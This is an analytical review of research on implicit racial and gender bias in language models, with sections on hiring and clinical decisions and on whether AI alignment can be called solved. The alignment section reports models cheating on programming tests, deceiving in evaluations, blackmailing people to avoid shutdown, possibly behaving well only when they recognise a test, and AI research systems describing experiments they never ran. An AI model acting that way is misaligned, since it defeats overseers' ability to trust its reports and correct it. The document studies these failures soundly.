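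The researchers inserted each tweet into a prompt that never mentioned race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and measured the probability the model gave to adjectives like "intelligent" or "lazy". They tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The adjectives that the models linked most strongly with African American English were more negative than any stereotypes about African Americans that psychologists had recorded in a series of surveys since 1933. When the prompt named African Americans directly, most of the models gave more positive adjectives than people had in any of those surveys. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models trained on human feedback, the top adjectives were all positive when the prompt named the group but all negative when it contained only text in the dialect.

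The models also assigned speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models preferred conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for Standard American English. For defendants who had committed first-degree murder, they preferred the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for Standard American English.

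The meaning-matched tweets are good evidence that dialect alone affects the models' judgements, though these percentages don't predict real verdicts, because courts don't decide cases from tweets. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against nonstandard writing couldn't fully explain the results.

The other main test adapts the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words under time pressure and reveal associations through their reaction times. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, replaced reaction times with a choice. The model gets a shuffled list of words about careers and families and has to write a name, such as Ben or Julia, next to each. The score is

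share of career words given to Ben + share of family words given to Julia − 1

The bias score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no preference. If a model gives Ben six of seven career words and Julia five of seven family words, it scores 0.57. The final version appeared in *PNAS* in 2025 and covered 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. Models that showed little bias on direct questions had significant biases in the expected direction on 15 of them.

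Bai and colleagues added a second test, in which a model writes short profiles of two people and then decides who should get which role. They chose a comparison because implicit bias in people predicts choices between two candidates better than it predicts ratings of individual candidates.

### What post-training does to implicit bias

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was not trained on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives the models associated with African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05 when the prompt named the group. When the prompt gave only the dialect, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, which could easily be chance. They argue that this is because developers filter out and train against the racism they know about, while common preference datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the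 two dialects equally.

Two commercial models can differ in many ways besides human feedback. Barnhart and colleagues avoided this problem by training Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B themselves. Changing the training method, using two other preference datasets, and making three passes through the data instead of one each made similarly little difference to bias against the dialect. With DPO on Llama 3, the dialect's association with personality traits rose by an average of 0.175 on a logarithmic scale when the tweets had matching meanings. But the rise was nearly the same for every trait, so flattering and insulting adjectives kept roughly their old order. With SFT before DPO, the average change was only 0.053.

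The bias in Llama 3 also differed from the one Hofmann and colleagues described. The model linked African American English with both very negative and very positive traits, and the standard dialect with neutral ones. But when the tweets differed in meaning, nearly every model linked African American English with less prestigious occupations, as Hofmann and colleagues had found.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Blind* that post-training can even increase implicit bias. Some of their 9,232 prompts asked directly whether the model agreed that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet", while others only asked it to pair the words. On the direct questions, the share of biased answers was 49.6% for the base Llama 3 70B and 8.1% for the post-trained version. On the pairing task, where 50% would mean no preference, the share rose from 64.1% to 91.4%.

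"Black" and "white" are also colours, which explains much of the result. When the prompt made clear that the words referred to colours, the post-trained model's score was almost the same, at 93.6%. When the prompt used names such as DeShawn and Jake, the score was 38.5%, which leans in the opposite direction. Sun and colleagues count a pairing as biased whenever someone could plausibly read it as racial. That is a reasonable standard for a public product, but the study doesn't show that post-training made the model more prejudiced against people it recognised as Black.

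In the smaller Llama 3 8B, the researchers copied the model's internal state at the words "black" and "white" into a question about whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. The answers favoured "colour" when the state came from the post-trained model, but leaned slightly towards "race" when it came from the base model. The researchers suggest that the model's learned caution about race takes effect only if it represents the words as racial.

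Post-training does reduce some biases that models show without being asked about them directly. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, gave 77 models sentence openings such as "We are" to complete. Nearly all the base models produced completions that favoured the speaker's own group and disparaged others, but only some of the post-trained models did.

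### Seven ways of asking

The evidence discussed so far concerns models from 2025 or earlier. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1, with about 45,000 prompts. The prompts covered nine kinds of bias, including bias by caste, accent and political party, and seven tasks, such as choosing a leader and filling in a blank. All of the researchers work at the company Enkrypt AI.

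The paper's averages don't support its general conclusion that models resist stereotypes on explicit tasks and reproduce them on implicit ones. The table shows how often the models refused and what share of their answers matched the stereotype. A share of 50% would mean no preference.

| | Choosing between groups: refused | Choosing between groups: stereotyped | Completing a sentence: refused | Completing a sentence: stereotyped |
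|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 16.1% | 98.0% | 9.7% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22.9% | 100% | 1.6% | 57.4% |

Choosing between groups is the most explicit task, yet it produced the most stereotyped answers. The models refused more often, but when they answered, they almost always followed the stereotype. On another explicit task, judging which of two scenarios was more plausible, the average score was 53.7%, close to neutral, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 15.6%. The results therefore support the narrower claim that a model's score on one test of bias is a poor predictor of its score on another.

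A second, more convincing finding comes from Kumar and colleagues, who asked models to fill a blank with a social group. The models refused more often when the description was insulting than when it was flattering. For race, they refused 13.6% of negative descriptions and 3.4% of positive ones; for caste, they refused 8.7% and 1.0%. A model might decline to call a low caste "polluted" but readily call a high caste "pure". Raters can easily spot an insult, but few people are offended by praise for a privileged group when they read it on its own.

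Kumar and colleagues also report more stereotyping for types of bias with fewer published benchmarks. Caste, with one benchmark, scored 72.7%, and race, with seven, scored 60.6%. But the relationship is weak, since gender, with eight benchmarks, scored about the same as geography, with one.

### Decisions about job applicants

Stereotypes matter more when they affect decisions about people, such as whom to hire. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested LLMs' hiring decisions using real CVs from information technology, changing the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions not to discriminate.

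In a simple version of the task, these instructions kept differences in interview rates close to zero. Adding details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points, which consistently favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

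Asking these three models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the gap. Telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back, although that test used the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone.

Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender. Its reasoning never mentioned either, so reading the explanations would not have revealed the problem. The models also responded to subtler cues. On CVs without names, several favoured applicants who belonged to an alumni group of a historically Black college.

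The size of these gaps depends heavily on the set-up. Karvonen and Marks cite a large study by An and colleagues that included job descriptions and locations and found gaps of only 1–2%. Their own prompts typically had no detailed job description, and an employer who supplied one might get different results.

### Inherited bias or overcorrection?

Employers have historically discriminated against Black applicants and women, so a gap in their favour is unlikely to be a simple copy of that history. One obvious explanation is that post-training or the instructions against discrimination pushed the models past equal treatment. Karvonen and Marks tested whether the companies' own statements about diversity were responsible by removing them from Meta's description, and the gaps stayed about the same.

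The result for names in *Aligned but Blind* also fits overcorrection. The post-trained model went against the stereotype when race was easy to recognise, but followed it when the words were ambiguous. Dialect fits less well, because GPT-4 still linked African American English with negative traits even though the dialect is a strong cue to race. Perhaps models learn to avoid stereotyping based on names and group labels, because developers test for those, but not based on grammar.

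The models could also have inherited the preference from more recent text, such as articles that encourage companies to hire more women. The instructions against discrimination can't be the whole explanation, because the same instructions produced almost no gap in the simple task. Researchers would have to run the same CVs through a model at each stage of training to separate the possibilities. Marin-Llobet and colleagues ask developers to give outside researchers this kind of access.

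Labelers face the same problem whichever group the model favors. A labeler who reads a recommendation to interview a Black woman has no more reason to object than one who reads the same recommendation for a white man. If training did cause the overcorrection, ordinary preference data would be poorly suited to revealing it.

### Decisions about patients

The main clinical study suggests the opposite. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the word association and decision tests from Bai and colleagues, adapted to medicine. They ran the main tests between May and July 2025 on models including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two DeepSeek models. The average association score was 0.38, and for race it was 0.61. GPT-4o almost always paired words such as "reliable" with white patients and words such as "non-compliant" with Black patients.

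In the decision test, a model might write profiles of a Black and a white patient and then pick the one more likely to follow medical advice. Across all the topics, 66.4% of valid decisions followed the stereotype, compared with 50% for a model with no preference. In one case, GPT-4o's stated reason was that the Black patient had "expressed distrust", although the prompt contained nothing about the patients' behaviour.

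These decisions are artificial, since the model invents both patients and has to label them. A doctor would normally ask about one patient and supply a medical history. Jia and colleagues also changed the demographic labels on real, de-identified hospital cases and found significant shifts in GPT-4o's recommendations, reporting a "bias rate" of 90%. This test is closer to practice, but the rate doesn't measure how much worse any patient's care would have been.

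The hiring and clinical results are compatible. The hiring models had instructions not to discriminate and assessed each applicant separately from a detailed CV. In the clinical test, the models had no such instruction and no comparable detail about the patients, and they had to give one patient the worse label.

### Do associations predict decisions?

Psychologists have argued for years about what the Implicit Association Test measures, and Apsel and Jones describe two views. In the older view, the test reveals attitudes that people can't or won't admit. In the newer view, it mostly reflects patterns in a person's surroundings, which people can learn without agreeing with them. The newer view suits language models better, but it also makes a biased association weaker evidence of a biased decision.

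In the figures Jia and colleagues report, stronger associations appear to predict fewer discriminatory decisions, although they claim the opposite. For race, the odds ratio was 0.166, so a one-point rise in the association score went with an 83% fall in the odds of a stereotyped decision. The ratios for gender and healthcare were even lower. Jia and colleagues suggest that obvious bias triggers a model's safety training, but this would make a high association score a sign of fairer decisions.

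The averages for whole topics don't match well either. On scales that both run from −1 to 1, associations about wealth and education were strong (0.56), but the corresponding decisions scored only 0.12. For religion, associations scored 0.18 and decisions 0.40. An association test can therefore help locate possible discrimination, but only a test of the decisions themselves can establish that it happens.

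Some differences are also justified. A doctor should consider a patient's age and sex when deciding which diseases are likely, and a model that ignored them would give worse advice. Jia and colleagues count it as bias when a model links "scientific" with Western medicine and "superstitious" with traditional Chinese medicine, but many doctors would call at least the first link accurate. A model that says Brahmins were "considered pure and sacred" may be reporting what people believed rather than agreeing with it.

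This objection is much weaker against tests that change only the name. If two applicants have the same CV, a difference in their qualifications can't explain why one gets an interview and the other doesn't.

### What reduces the bias

The easiest remedy is a better prompt. Jia and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o to be fair lowered its average association score by 0.26. When GPT-4o reviewed and corrected DeepSeek-V3's answers, the score fell by 0.47, though bias fell in only three quarters of the topics. *Could you be wrong* (2025) suggests asking a model that question after it answers. In one example, ChatGPT then pointed out the bias in its own word associations. But the user has to think to ask, and the instructions in the hiring study stopped working when the prompt became more realistic.

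Reasoning helps some models. Apsel and Jones reran the association test on the 15 stereotypes for which Bai and colleagues had found consistent bias.

| Models | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The result for Claude is the clearest, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in one model. For OpenAI they compared two different models, and for Llama they asked the model to think step by step. Reasoning did not weaken associations with neutral words such as "cause" and "restore". Apsel and Jones infer that reasoning may let a model apply values it learned in training, which cover stereotypes but not ordinary vocabulary. They caution that reasoning might only improve scores on this particular test. The hiring gap returned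 under stricter selection, which is a good reason to take that caution seriously.

Karvonen and Marks instead changed the models' internal states. They averaged a model's states for texts about Black and white people and took the difference as a direction, u, that represents race. They did the same for gender. While the model reads a CV, each internal state v becomes

v − (v · u − b) · u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups. After this change, the model's state is equally far along the direction for every applicant. The gaps fell to less than 2.5 points in every test and usually to less than 1, even when the cue was a college rather than a name. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by less than half a point for two of the models and by 3.7 points for the worst affected, Gemma-3 12B. Only someone with access to a model's internals can use the method, so an employer who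 rents a commercial chatbot would depend on the developer.

Sun and colleagues did almost the reverse and made the model represent race more strongly. They took Llama 3 8B's internal states for the words in "Race: black and white" and inserted them when the model read the ambiguous word lists. Biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning on 431 examples that treated the words as racial lowered the figure to about 42%, slightly past the neutral 50%. Fine-tuning only the first 20 of the 32 layers worked as well as fine-tuning all of them and left the model better able to answer a set of questions about race. It failed to give a clear answer to 3.7% of them, compared with 16.8% when all layers were fine-tuned and 0.7% before fine-tuning.

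Hiding race from a model and drawing its attention to race are remedies for different failures. A hiring model has no need to use an applicant's race. A model that pairs "black" with "guilty" may need to recognize that the words could refer to people before any training against racism can help. Applying either remedy everywhere could do harm, for example by hiding a patient's sex from a model that needs it for a diagnosis.

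A more direct approach would be to change the preference data. Developers could collect answers to pairs of prompts that differ only in a name or dialect and reward the model for treating both prompts alike. Barnhart and colleagues tried something fairly similar when they translated a preference dataset into African American English. Training on it shifted the model's associations somewhat, but the basic pattern remained. Their dataset exposed the model to the dialect without rewarding equal treatment, so the paired approach still needs a proper test.

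Human review is unlikely to catch the biases that raters miss. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe hiring experiments by Wilson and colleagues in which people worked with a biased AI system. Participants copied the system's racial preferences almost exactly when its bias was moderate, and resisted only when it was extreme. Marin-Llobet and colleagues therefore propose a public register of biases, the same indirect tests for every model, and rules against releasing a model that is more biased than its predecessor. Regulators would first have to choose the tests, and results can differ greatly between them. GPT-5.4-mini's answers were 100% stereotyped on one task and 57% on another.

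## Whether alignment can be called solved

"Alignment is solved" can mean at least three different things:

- Current models behave acceptably.
- Today's methods will keep working as models become more capable.
- Nobody needs to do anything further.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. For example, a chatbot's truthful answers this year don't prove that the same training will work on a model whose output nobody can check. Even if the training would work on every future model, developers would still have to use it.

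Few researchers defend all three. Even one of the more optimistic recent essays, by Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, is titled *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Leike thinks current models behave much better than their predecessors and the rest of the problem increasingly looks solvable.

### Are hallucination and bias alignment failures?

Someone who thinks alignment is solved could accept all the evidence on hallucination and bias and reply that these are not alignment problems.

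This reply is partly right about hallucination. When a model invents a birthday, it lacks the fact because of limited capability or data, but stating a date anyway is a behaviour. Users expect a guess to come with a warning, so a model that presents one as fact isn't acting as they intend, which is an alignment failure by the usual definition.

However, a model can give that warning only if it has some internal signal of what it doesn't know, and this signal is weak for obscure facts. Many of these errors therefore reflect two limits of capability, because the model lacks both the fact and a reliable sign that it is missing. The developer still decides whether such a model should answer obscure questions at all.

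Social bias is harder to attribute to a lack of ability than hallucination is, because a model that can assess a CV without a name could give the same assessment whatever name is on it.

Bias is also harder to judge than a factual error, such as a wrong birthday, because people disagree about the right answer. One employer may want identical decisions on identical CVs. Another may want equal interview rates for two groups, or a preference that makes up for past discrimination. These aims can conflict, so someone has to choose between them before anyone can judge whether the model is doing what it should.

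If hallucination is mainly a limit of capability, it isn't evidence that alignment is unsolved, and it should become less common as models learn more and search better. But in that case, a lawyer couldn't trust a model's citations just because alignment was solved. If hallucination and bias are alignment failures, current models don't yet behave acceptably in many ordinary uses, and anyone who calls alignment solved must mean something narrower by "alignment", such as the absence of deception and sabotage.

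The two readings also lead to different predictions. Errors that come from missing ability should shrink as models improve, regardless of what raters prefer, but those that come from what training rewards should last longer if they please people, and may even grow.

### Fifty findings, tested again

Some evidence on this comes from Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*. The two Stanford researchers took 50 widely cited findings about language models and repeated the experiments on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line and estimated how much of the effect remained at the end of September 2026:

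e = effect in current models / effect in the original paper

If e is 1, the effect is as strong as first reported, and if e is 0, it has gone. Queen and Zou call a finding "expired" if e is 0.2 or less. For example, if a paper reported that a misleading hint lowered accuracy by 40 percentage points, the finding would expire once the drop fell to 8 points.

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
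| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, fabricating citations, abandoning correct answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Some social biases, hallucinations in niche fields, invented software packages |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Praise that follows the user's preference, favouring the model's own text, uneven "random" numbers |

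In 2023, 55% of the citations that ChatGPT gave in short literature reviews were fake. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the models rarely fabricated a citation. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, puts the best current models' fabrication rate on this test at or near zero.

This is consistent with the much higher error rates that other researchers measured in early 2026. They tested older models, many of their questions concerned little-cited papers, and, unlike in the 2023 experiment, they also counted as errors real sources that didn't support the claim.

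The pattern gives some support to both readings. Most of the findings that no longer hold concerned failures of capability, while most of those that persisted or grew concerned preference and judgement.

Progress on sycophancy is mixed. Models have largely stopped giving up correct answers when a user objects, and six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception no longer hold. But praise that follows the user's preference has increased, possibly because users tend to like praise and it doesn't lower a model's score on accuracy tests, as giving up a correct answer does.

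Sycophancy in general is not clearly getting worse. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that every model tested was sycophantic, giving more considerations for the user's side than against it, but that this tendency has risen only slightly since 2024, by a statistically insignificant amount. Even if the rise continued, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the chatbots deliberately made more sycophantic for the study. Tailored praise can increase while one-sided advice stays level, because they are different behaviours.

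Optimists can point out that 39 of the 50 findings have expired or weakened. Sceptics can reply that 28 of them haven't expired, and that social biases are among those that only weakened. The tendency to stereotype Black women as resilient lasted more than three years, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, a summary of a report in *Nature*.

UA.News also gives an average lifetime of about 16 months, but this is too low because it excludes flaws that still exist, whose full lifetimes aren't yet known. Gubailovsky (2026), in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports that about 60% of the flaws were still visible two years after publication.

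The sample probably favours an optimistic conclusion. Developers have the most reason to fix widely cited flaws, and a newer model may have been pretrained on the original paper, including its test questions. The findings also date from late 2022 to late 2025, so they can't include any flaw that first appeared in the models of 2026. Queen and Zou published the study as a web page without peer review. Since each verdict describes a trend across 20 models, a flaw can expire overall but remain strong in the model someone uses.

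### The case for optimism

In early 2025, Leike was worried about alignment. Developers were rapidly increasing their use of reinforcement learning, which had long been feared to produce models that pursue their own goals and deceive people about them. The behavior of several models seemed to confirm this fear. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on programming tasks by exploiting the test cases, o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations, and most of the models Leike discusses would blackmail people in a test scenario to avoid being shut down.

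Anthropic uses automated audits to measure such behaviour. One model, the auditor, receives a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to make the model under test misbehave. A third model judges the transcript.

By this measure, models improved considerably within six months. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, misbehaved much less than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May. Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with it. To reduce harmful acts by models working on their own, such as blackmail, Anthropic added some example answers, reinforcement learning prompts and synthetic preference data to its training. The rate of these acts fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and had stayed there when Leike wrote.

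Leike concludes that simple interventions work very well. The models also became more capable during those months, so the results give some support to both the claim about current behaviour and the claim that the methods will keep working.

A model might behave well only because it recognises a test. Anthropic found a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise tests and removed it. Afterwards the model recognised tests less often and also misbehaved less. If its good behaviour had depended on recognising tests, it should have misbehaved more. Leike thinks test recognition has a fairly minor effect, but he doesn't claim to know whether this is true of other companies' models.

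The audits are less informative about hallucination and bias. Like a labeler, a judge that reads one transcript at a time can't detect unequal treatment. The audits Leike describes also test for misconduct, not factual errors such as wrong dates. A model could therefore improve greatly on them while its hallucination rate and hiring gaps stayed the same.

Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports on two researchers who are more optimistic about alignment than Leike. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety in December because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, now estimates a 5–8% chance that AI will cause human extinction even if alignment research makes no further progress, down from 40–50%.

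They argue in part that pretraining on human text has solved the problem of teaching AI systems what people value, which looked very hard a decade ago. Systems such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, had no obvious way to learn this. Language models acquire a good understanding of human values before post-training begins, so developers can use terms such as "helpful" or "harmless" in written principles and the model will interpret them roughly as intended.

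Understanding a value doesn't guarantee acting on it, though, and the text that taught models human values also taught them human stereotypes.

Garriga-Alonso also argues that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. He doesn't expect any single new model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models need enormous capital and improve fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been smooth. If he is right, a badly aligned model would be a serious mistake, but developers would be able to try again.

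Queen and Zou's expired findings give this view some support, since researchers described the flaws in public and many of those flaws disappeared. But the argument applies only to failures that somebody notices. People noticed the invented court cases because a judge or an opposing lawyer looked them up.

Leike also has a plan for aligning models that surpass people. Developers would first build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they have reason to trust. This model would then work out how to align more capable ones, so people wouldn't have to align a superintelligence directly. He thinks such a model is in sight. When he wrote his essay, Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code, doing most of the transcript reading, and had passed the team's interview on research brainstorming.

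The plan is structured like a proof by induction, with each trustworthy model helping to produce the next. Small failure rates compound over a long chain. Suppose each model has a 99% chance of passing on its alignment and nobody notices the failures. The chance that the chain is intact is about 90% after 10 models and 61% after 50. If people catch and repair nine failures out of ten, the chance after 50 models rises to 95%. So the plan depends heavily on people detecting failures, which may become harder as the models improve.

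### Overseeing work that people can't check

Leike says researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what their models produce. They rely on this when they write training data, read transcripts and decide whether a method has worked. Once they can't understand a model's work, he expects that many current approaches won't work the same way. He calls aligning such models the hard problem of alignment and considers it unsolved.

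Other researchers quoted by Transformer agree. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, regards overseeing systems smarter than people as the crucial problem, and nobody has yet seen how current methods cope with it. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, says the basic oversight methods have worked better than he expected, but he expects a lot to break once models are far beyond human ability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks trouble is particularly likely when models become more powerful than people, because they will then be able to do many more things, including hide what they are doing.

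Preference training shows in miniature why this is difficult. If no rater can check an answer, training rewards whatever looks best.

Researchers hope to help raters with other AI systems, and they can measure progress on some of these methods. Leike mentions a measure called PGR, for "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (accuracy with weak supervision − supervisor's accuracy) / (model's best possible accuracy − supervisor's accuracy)

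Suppose a weak supervisor gets 60% of questions right, and a stronger model could reach 80% with perfect supervision. If the stronger model reaches 75% under the weak supervisor, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75. Calculating PGR requires an answer key, so researchers can measure it only on questions whose answers somebody knows. They have to assume that the method will also work on questions whose answers nobody knows.

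Anthropic spent much of 2025 on what Leike calls hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. These tasks, such as deciding whether a research idea is worth pursuing, have no answer key. Leike suggests that an automated researcher may not need good taste, because it could try many ideas, discard the dull results and repeat the interesting ones several times.

A reader commenting on Leike's essay objects that repeating work with the same model won't catch that model's errors. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes. Three independent reviewers who each miss a certain error 20% of the time will all miss it less than 1% of the time, but three copies of one model with the same blind spot may all miss it 20% of the time. The reader adds that researchers use judgement throughout their work, even in deciding what to plot, so they can't separate out the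 parts that depend on judgement and check only those.

A test by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, reported by Inc. Russia, suggests that this worry is realistic. Ten specialists from US national laboratories chose 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Nine AI systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each worked on all 15, producing 135 papers. About 114 of the papers failed a research integrity check, mostly because the system described work it hadn't done. Some papers included figures that contradicted the system's logs.

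These are hallucinations, and they matter to Leike's plan because people would judge an automated researcher's methods partly by its own reports of its experiments.

The newest systems did better. GPT-6 Astra produced 11 papers without violations, GPT-5.6 Sol six, and Claude Opus 5.5 four, while the other six systems had at least one violation in every paper. But GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, and Queen and Zou found that three flaws had grown, including models' preference for their own text. Human scientists agreed with its assessments of scientific quality only about two thirds of the time. The problems were in physics and chemistry, so the results may not carry over to alignment research.

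People who agree on the facts can still disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, believes safe AI is possible but that companies must make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from sources such as nuclear reactors. Dividing Dalrymple's lower estimate of 5% by a million gives a risk of one in 20 million. A fall from 40% to 5% is a large improvement, but 5% is still far above the risk Russell would accept.

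Greenblatt has written that the existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with political will for international coordination and large investments in safety. Dalrymple's estimate is about the same, but he assumes no further progress in alignment. They are estimating slightly different things, and neither figure comes from a measured failure rate. Both are well informed, yet they reach similar numbers from very different assumptions, which suggests that the exact percentages deserve little weight.

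### Why a fix may not last

Another argument against calling alignment solved is that it would be a continuing process even if current methods work. Models, their uses and people's standards all change, and a behaviour that developers have corrected can return.

Models change quickly. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) lists 15 models tested between 30 May and 11 June 2026. By 17 August, ten of them were no longer available. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* puts the half-life of a model's use at about six weeks, based on figures from Vercel, which gives developers access to many AI models. That figure describes professional developers who can switch models easily, so it may not apply to the public. But a thorough safety test can easily take longer than six weeks.

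Repeating an old test on a new model can also give a misleading result. In the same study, eight of 11 current models failed a simple task under a tight output limit but succeeded with a looser one. Many newer models write out their reasoning first, which uses up the limit. An evaluator who kept the old setting might conclude that the models had become worse.

A model can change even when its name doesn't. Researchers at Princeton University and elsewhere examined this in an audit of how ChatGPT responds to users who show signs of delusion or conspiratorial thinking (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Spirals of Delusion*). Another model, Kimi K2, played the user in 14 scenarios, which included delusions of grandeur and conspiracy theories about vaccines. The researchers ran every scenario with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, both in the chat interface that ordinary people use and through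 the API that most researchers use, for a total of 56 conversations of 20 turns each.

Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded each answer for four kinds of good behaviour, such as pushing back against a false belief, and four kinds of bad behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-4o showed about three times as much bad behaviour per turn as ChatGPT-5. ChatGPT-5 was clearly better, but it was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back.

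ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in the chat interface, while ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API. Someone who tested only the API would therefore have overestimated the difference between the two models. OpenAI offers these API versions so that outsiders can evaluate the models behind ChatGPT.

Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API endpoint (the same named model at the same address) two months apart and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. OpenAI could have replaced the model behind the name, which ends in "latest", or changed its settings. The reversal would then be the result of a developer's decision rather than a spontaneous relapse. Even so, outside testers could no longer rely on the results from two months earlier to describe the current product.

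The audit had only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface. The research assistants' scores for individual behaviours agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41. The large differences are more trustworthy than the exact ratios, and one reversed endpoint doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

The sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 more clearly made a model worse. Gubailovsky recounts that OpenAI had trained the model too heavily on users' immediate approval and withdrew the update within days. The episode also supports the optimists' view that developers can correct mistakes quickly when users notice them.

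Some relapses are less serious than they look. When many people thought GPT-4 was getting worse, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence that it had lost any capability. Its responses to certain prompts had changed, so users needed slightly different prompts to get the same results. But a company with a product built around the old prompts would still have had to test and repair it.

Changes in use can make a problem grow even while models improve. Current models seldom fabricate citations in Queen and Zou's test, yet fabricated references in published research have become more common. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 hallucinated citations appeared in 2025. In a later study of scientific, engineering and computer science papers, described in Korea JoongAng Daily's *False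 citing*, the share of papers with a fake reference rose from one in 1,600 in 2023 to one in 435 in early 2026.

Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia University, attributes the rise to wider use of language models, including older ones, according to UA.News. Papers also take time to publish, so those from early 2026 reflect models from 2025 or earlier. The share may therefore fall once today's models have been in use for a while.

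People's standards also change. Zihan Chen, Di Zhu and Lei Nico Zheng studied more than 1.2 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and can vote that both are bad. Rzeczpospolita's *Czy inteligencja botów obniża się?* reports that, for the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, or about 21 points in a year. The share rose across several languages and levels of difficulty, and the same users became harsher over time.

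The votes date from May 2023 to August 2024, so the rate may have changed since. Over that period, though, the overall share of "both are bad" votes on the site only changed from 19.4% to 20.6%, even though much better models had been added. A developer who defined "acceptable" by users' complaints would have seen almost no progress.

### What "solved" could mean

The process argument tells us very little because its supporters can fit it to any test result. If a model fails, they can say that alignment needs more work, and if it passes, they can say that the next one might fail.

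In its modest form, the claim is only that alignment needs continuing maintenance, which is true of nearly every technology and compatible with the problem being solved. A city tests its drinking water every day and repairs its pipes when they leak, but we would still say that engineers know how to make water safe to drink.

The process argument becomes interesting when it includes the prediction that maintenance won't be enough because each new generation of models will need new research. To test this, researchers could publish a set of tests and pass marks now, and developers could train each new model they release using only today's methods. If the models kept passing as they became more capable, the prediction would be false. Setting the pass marks in advance would also prevent a success from being judged a failure because expectations had risen.

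But a few successes wouldn't prove much. If a recipe passes on five releases in a row, we can be 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than about 45% of releases, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Even this bound assumes that later models resemble earlier ones, which Leike and Hubinger doubt.

A pass mark for current behaviour has to name a failure, a use and a maximum rate. If a model fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a useful approximation:

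p ≈ 3/n

3,000 tests without a failure support a failure rate below one in 1,000, and three million support a rate below one in a million. Even one in a million isn't negligible for a popular chatbot. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users (cited in Kirgis et al.). If each received ten answers a week, a one-in-a-million failure rate would mean 8,000 failures every week. Russell's standard for catastrophic failures is far stricter, and no developer could show by testing alone that a system meets it.

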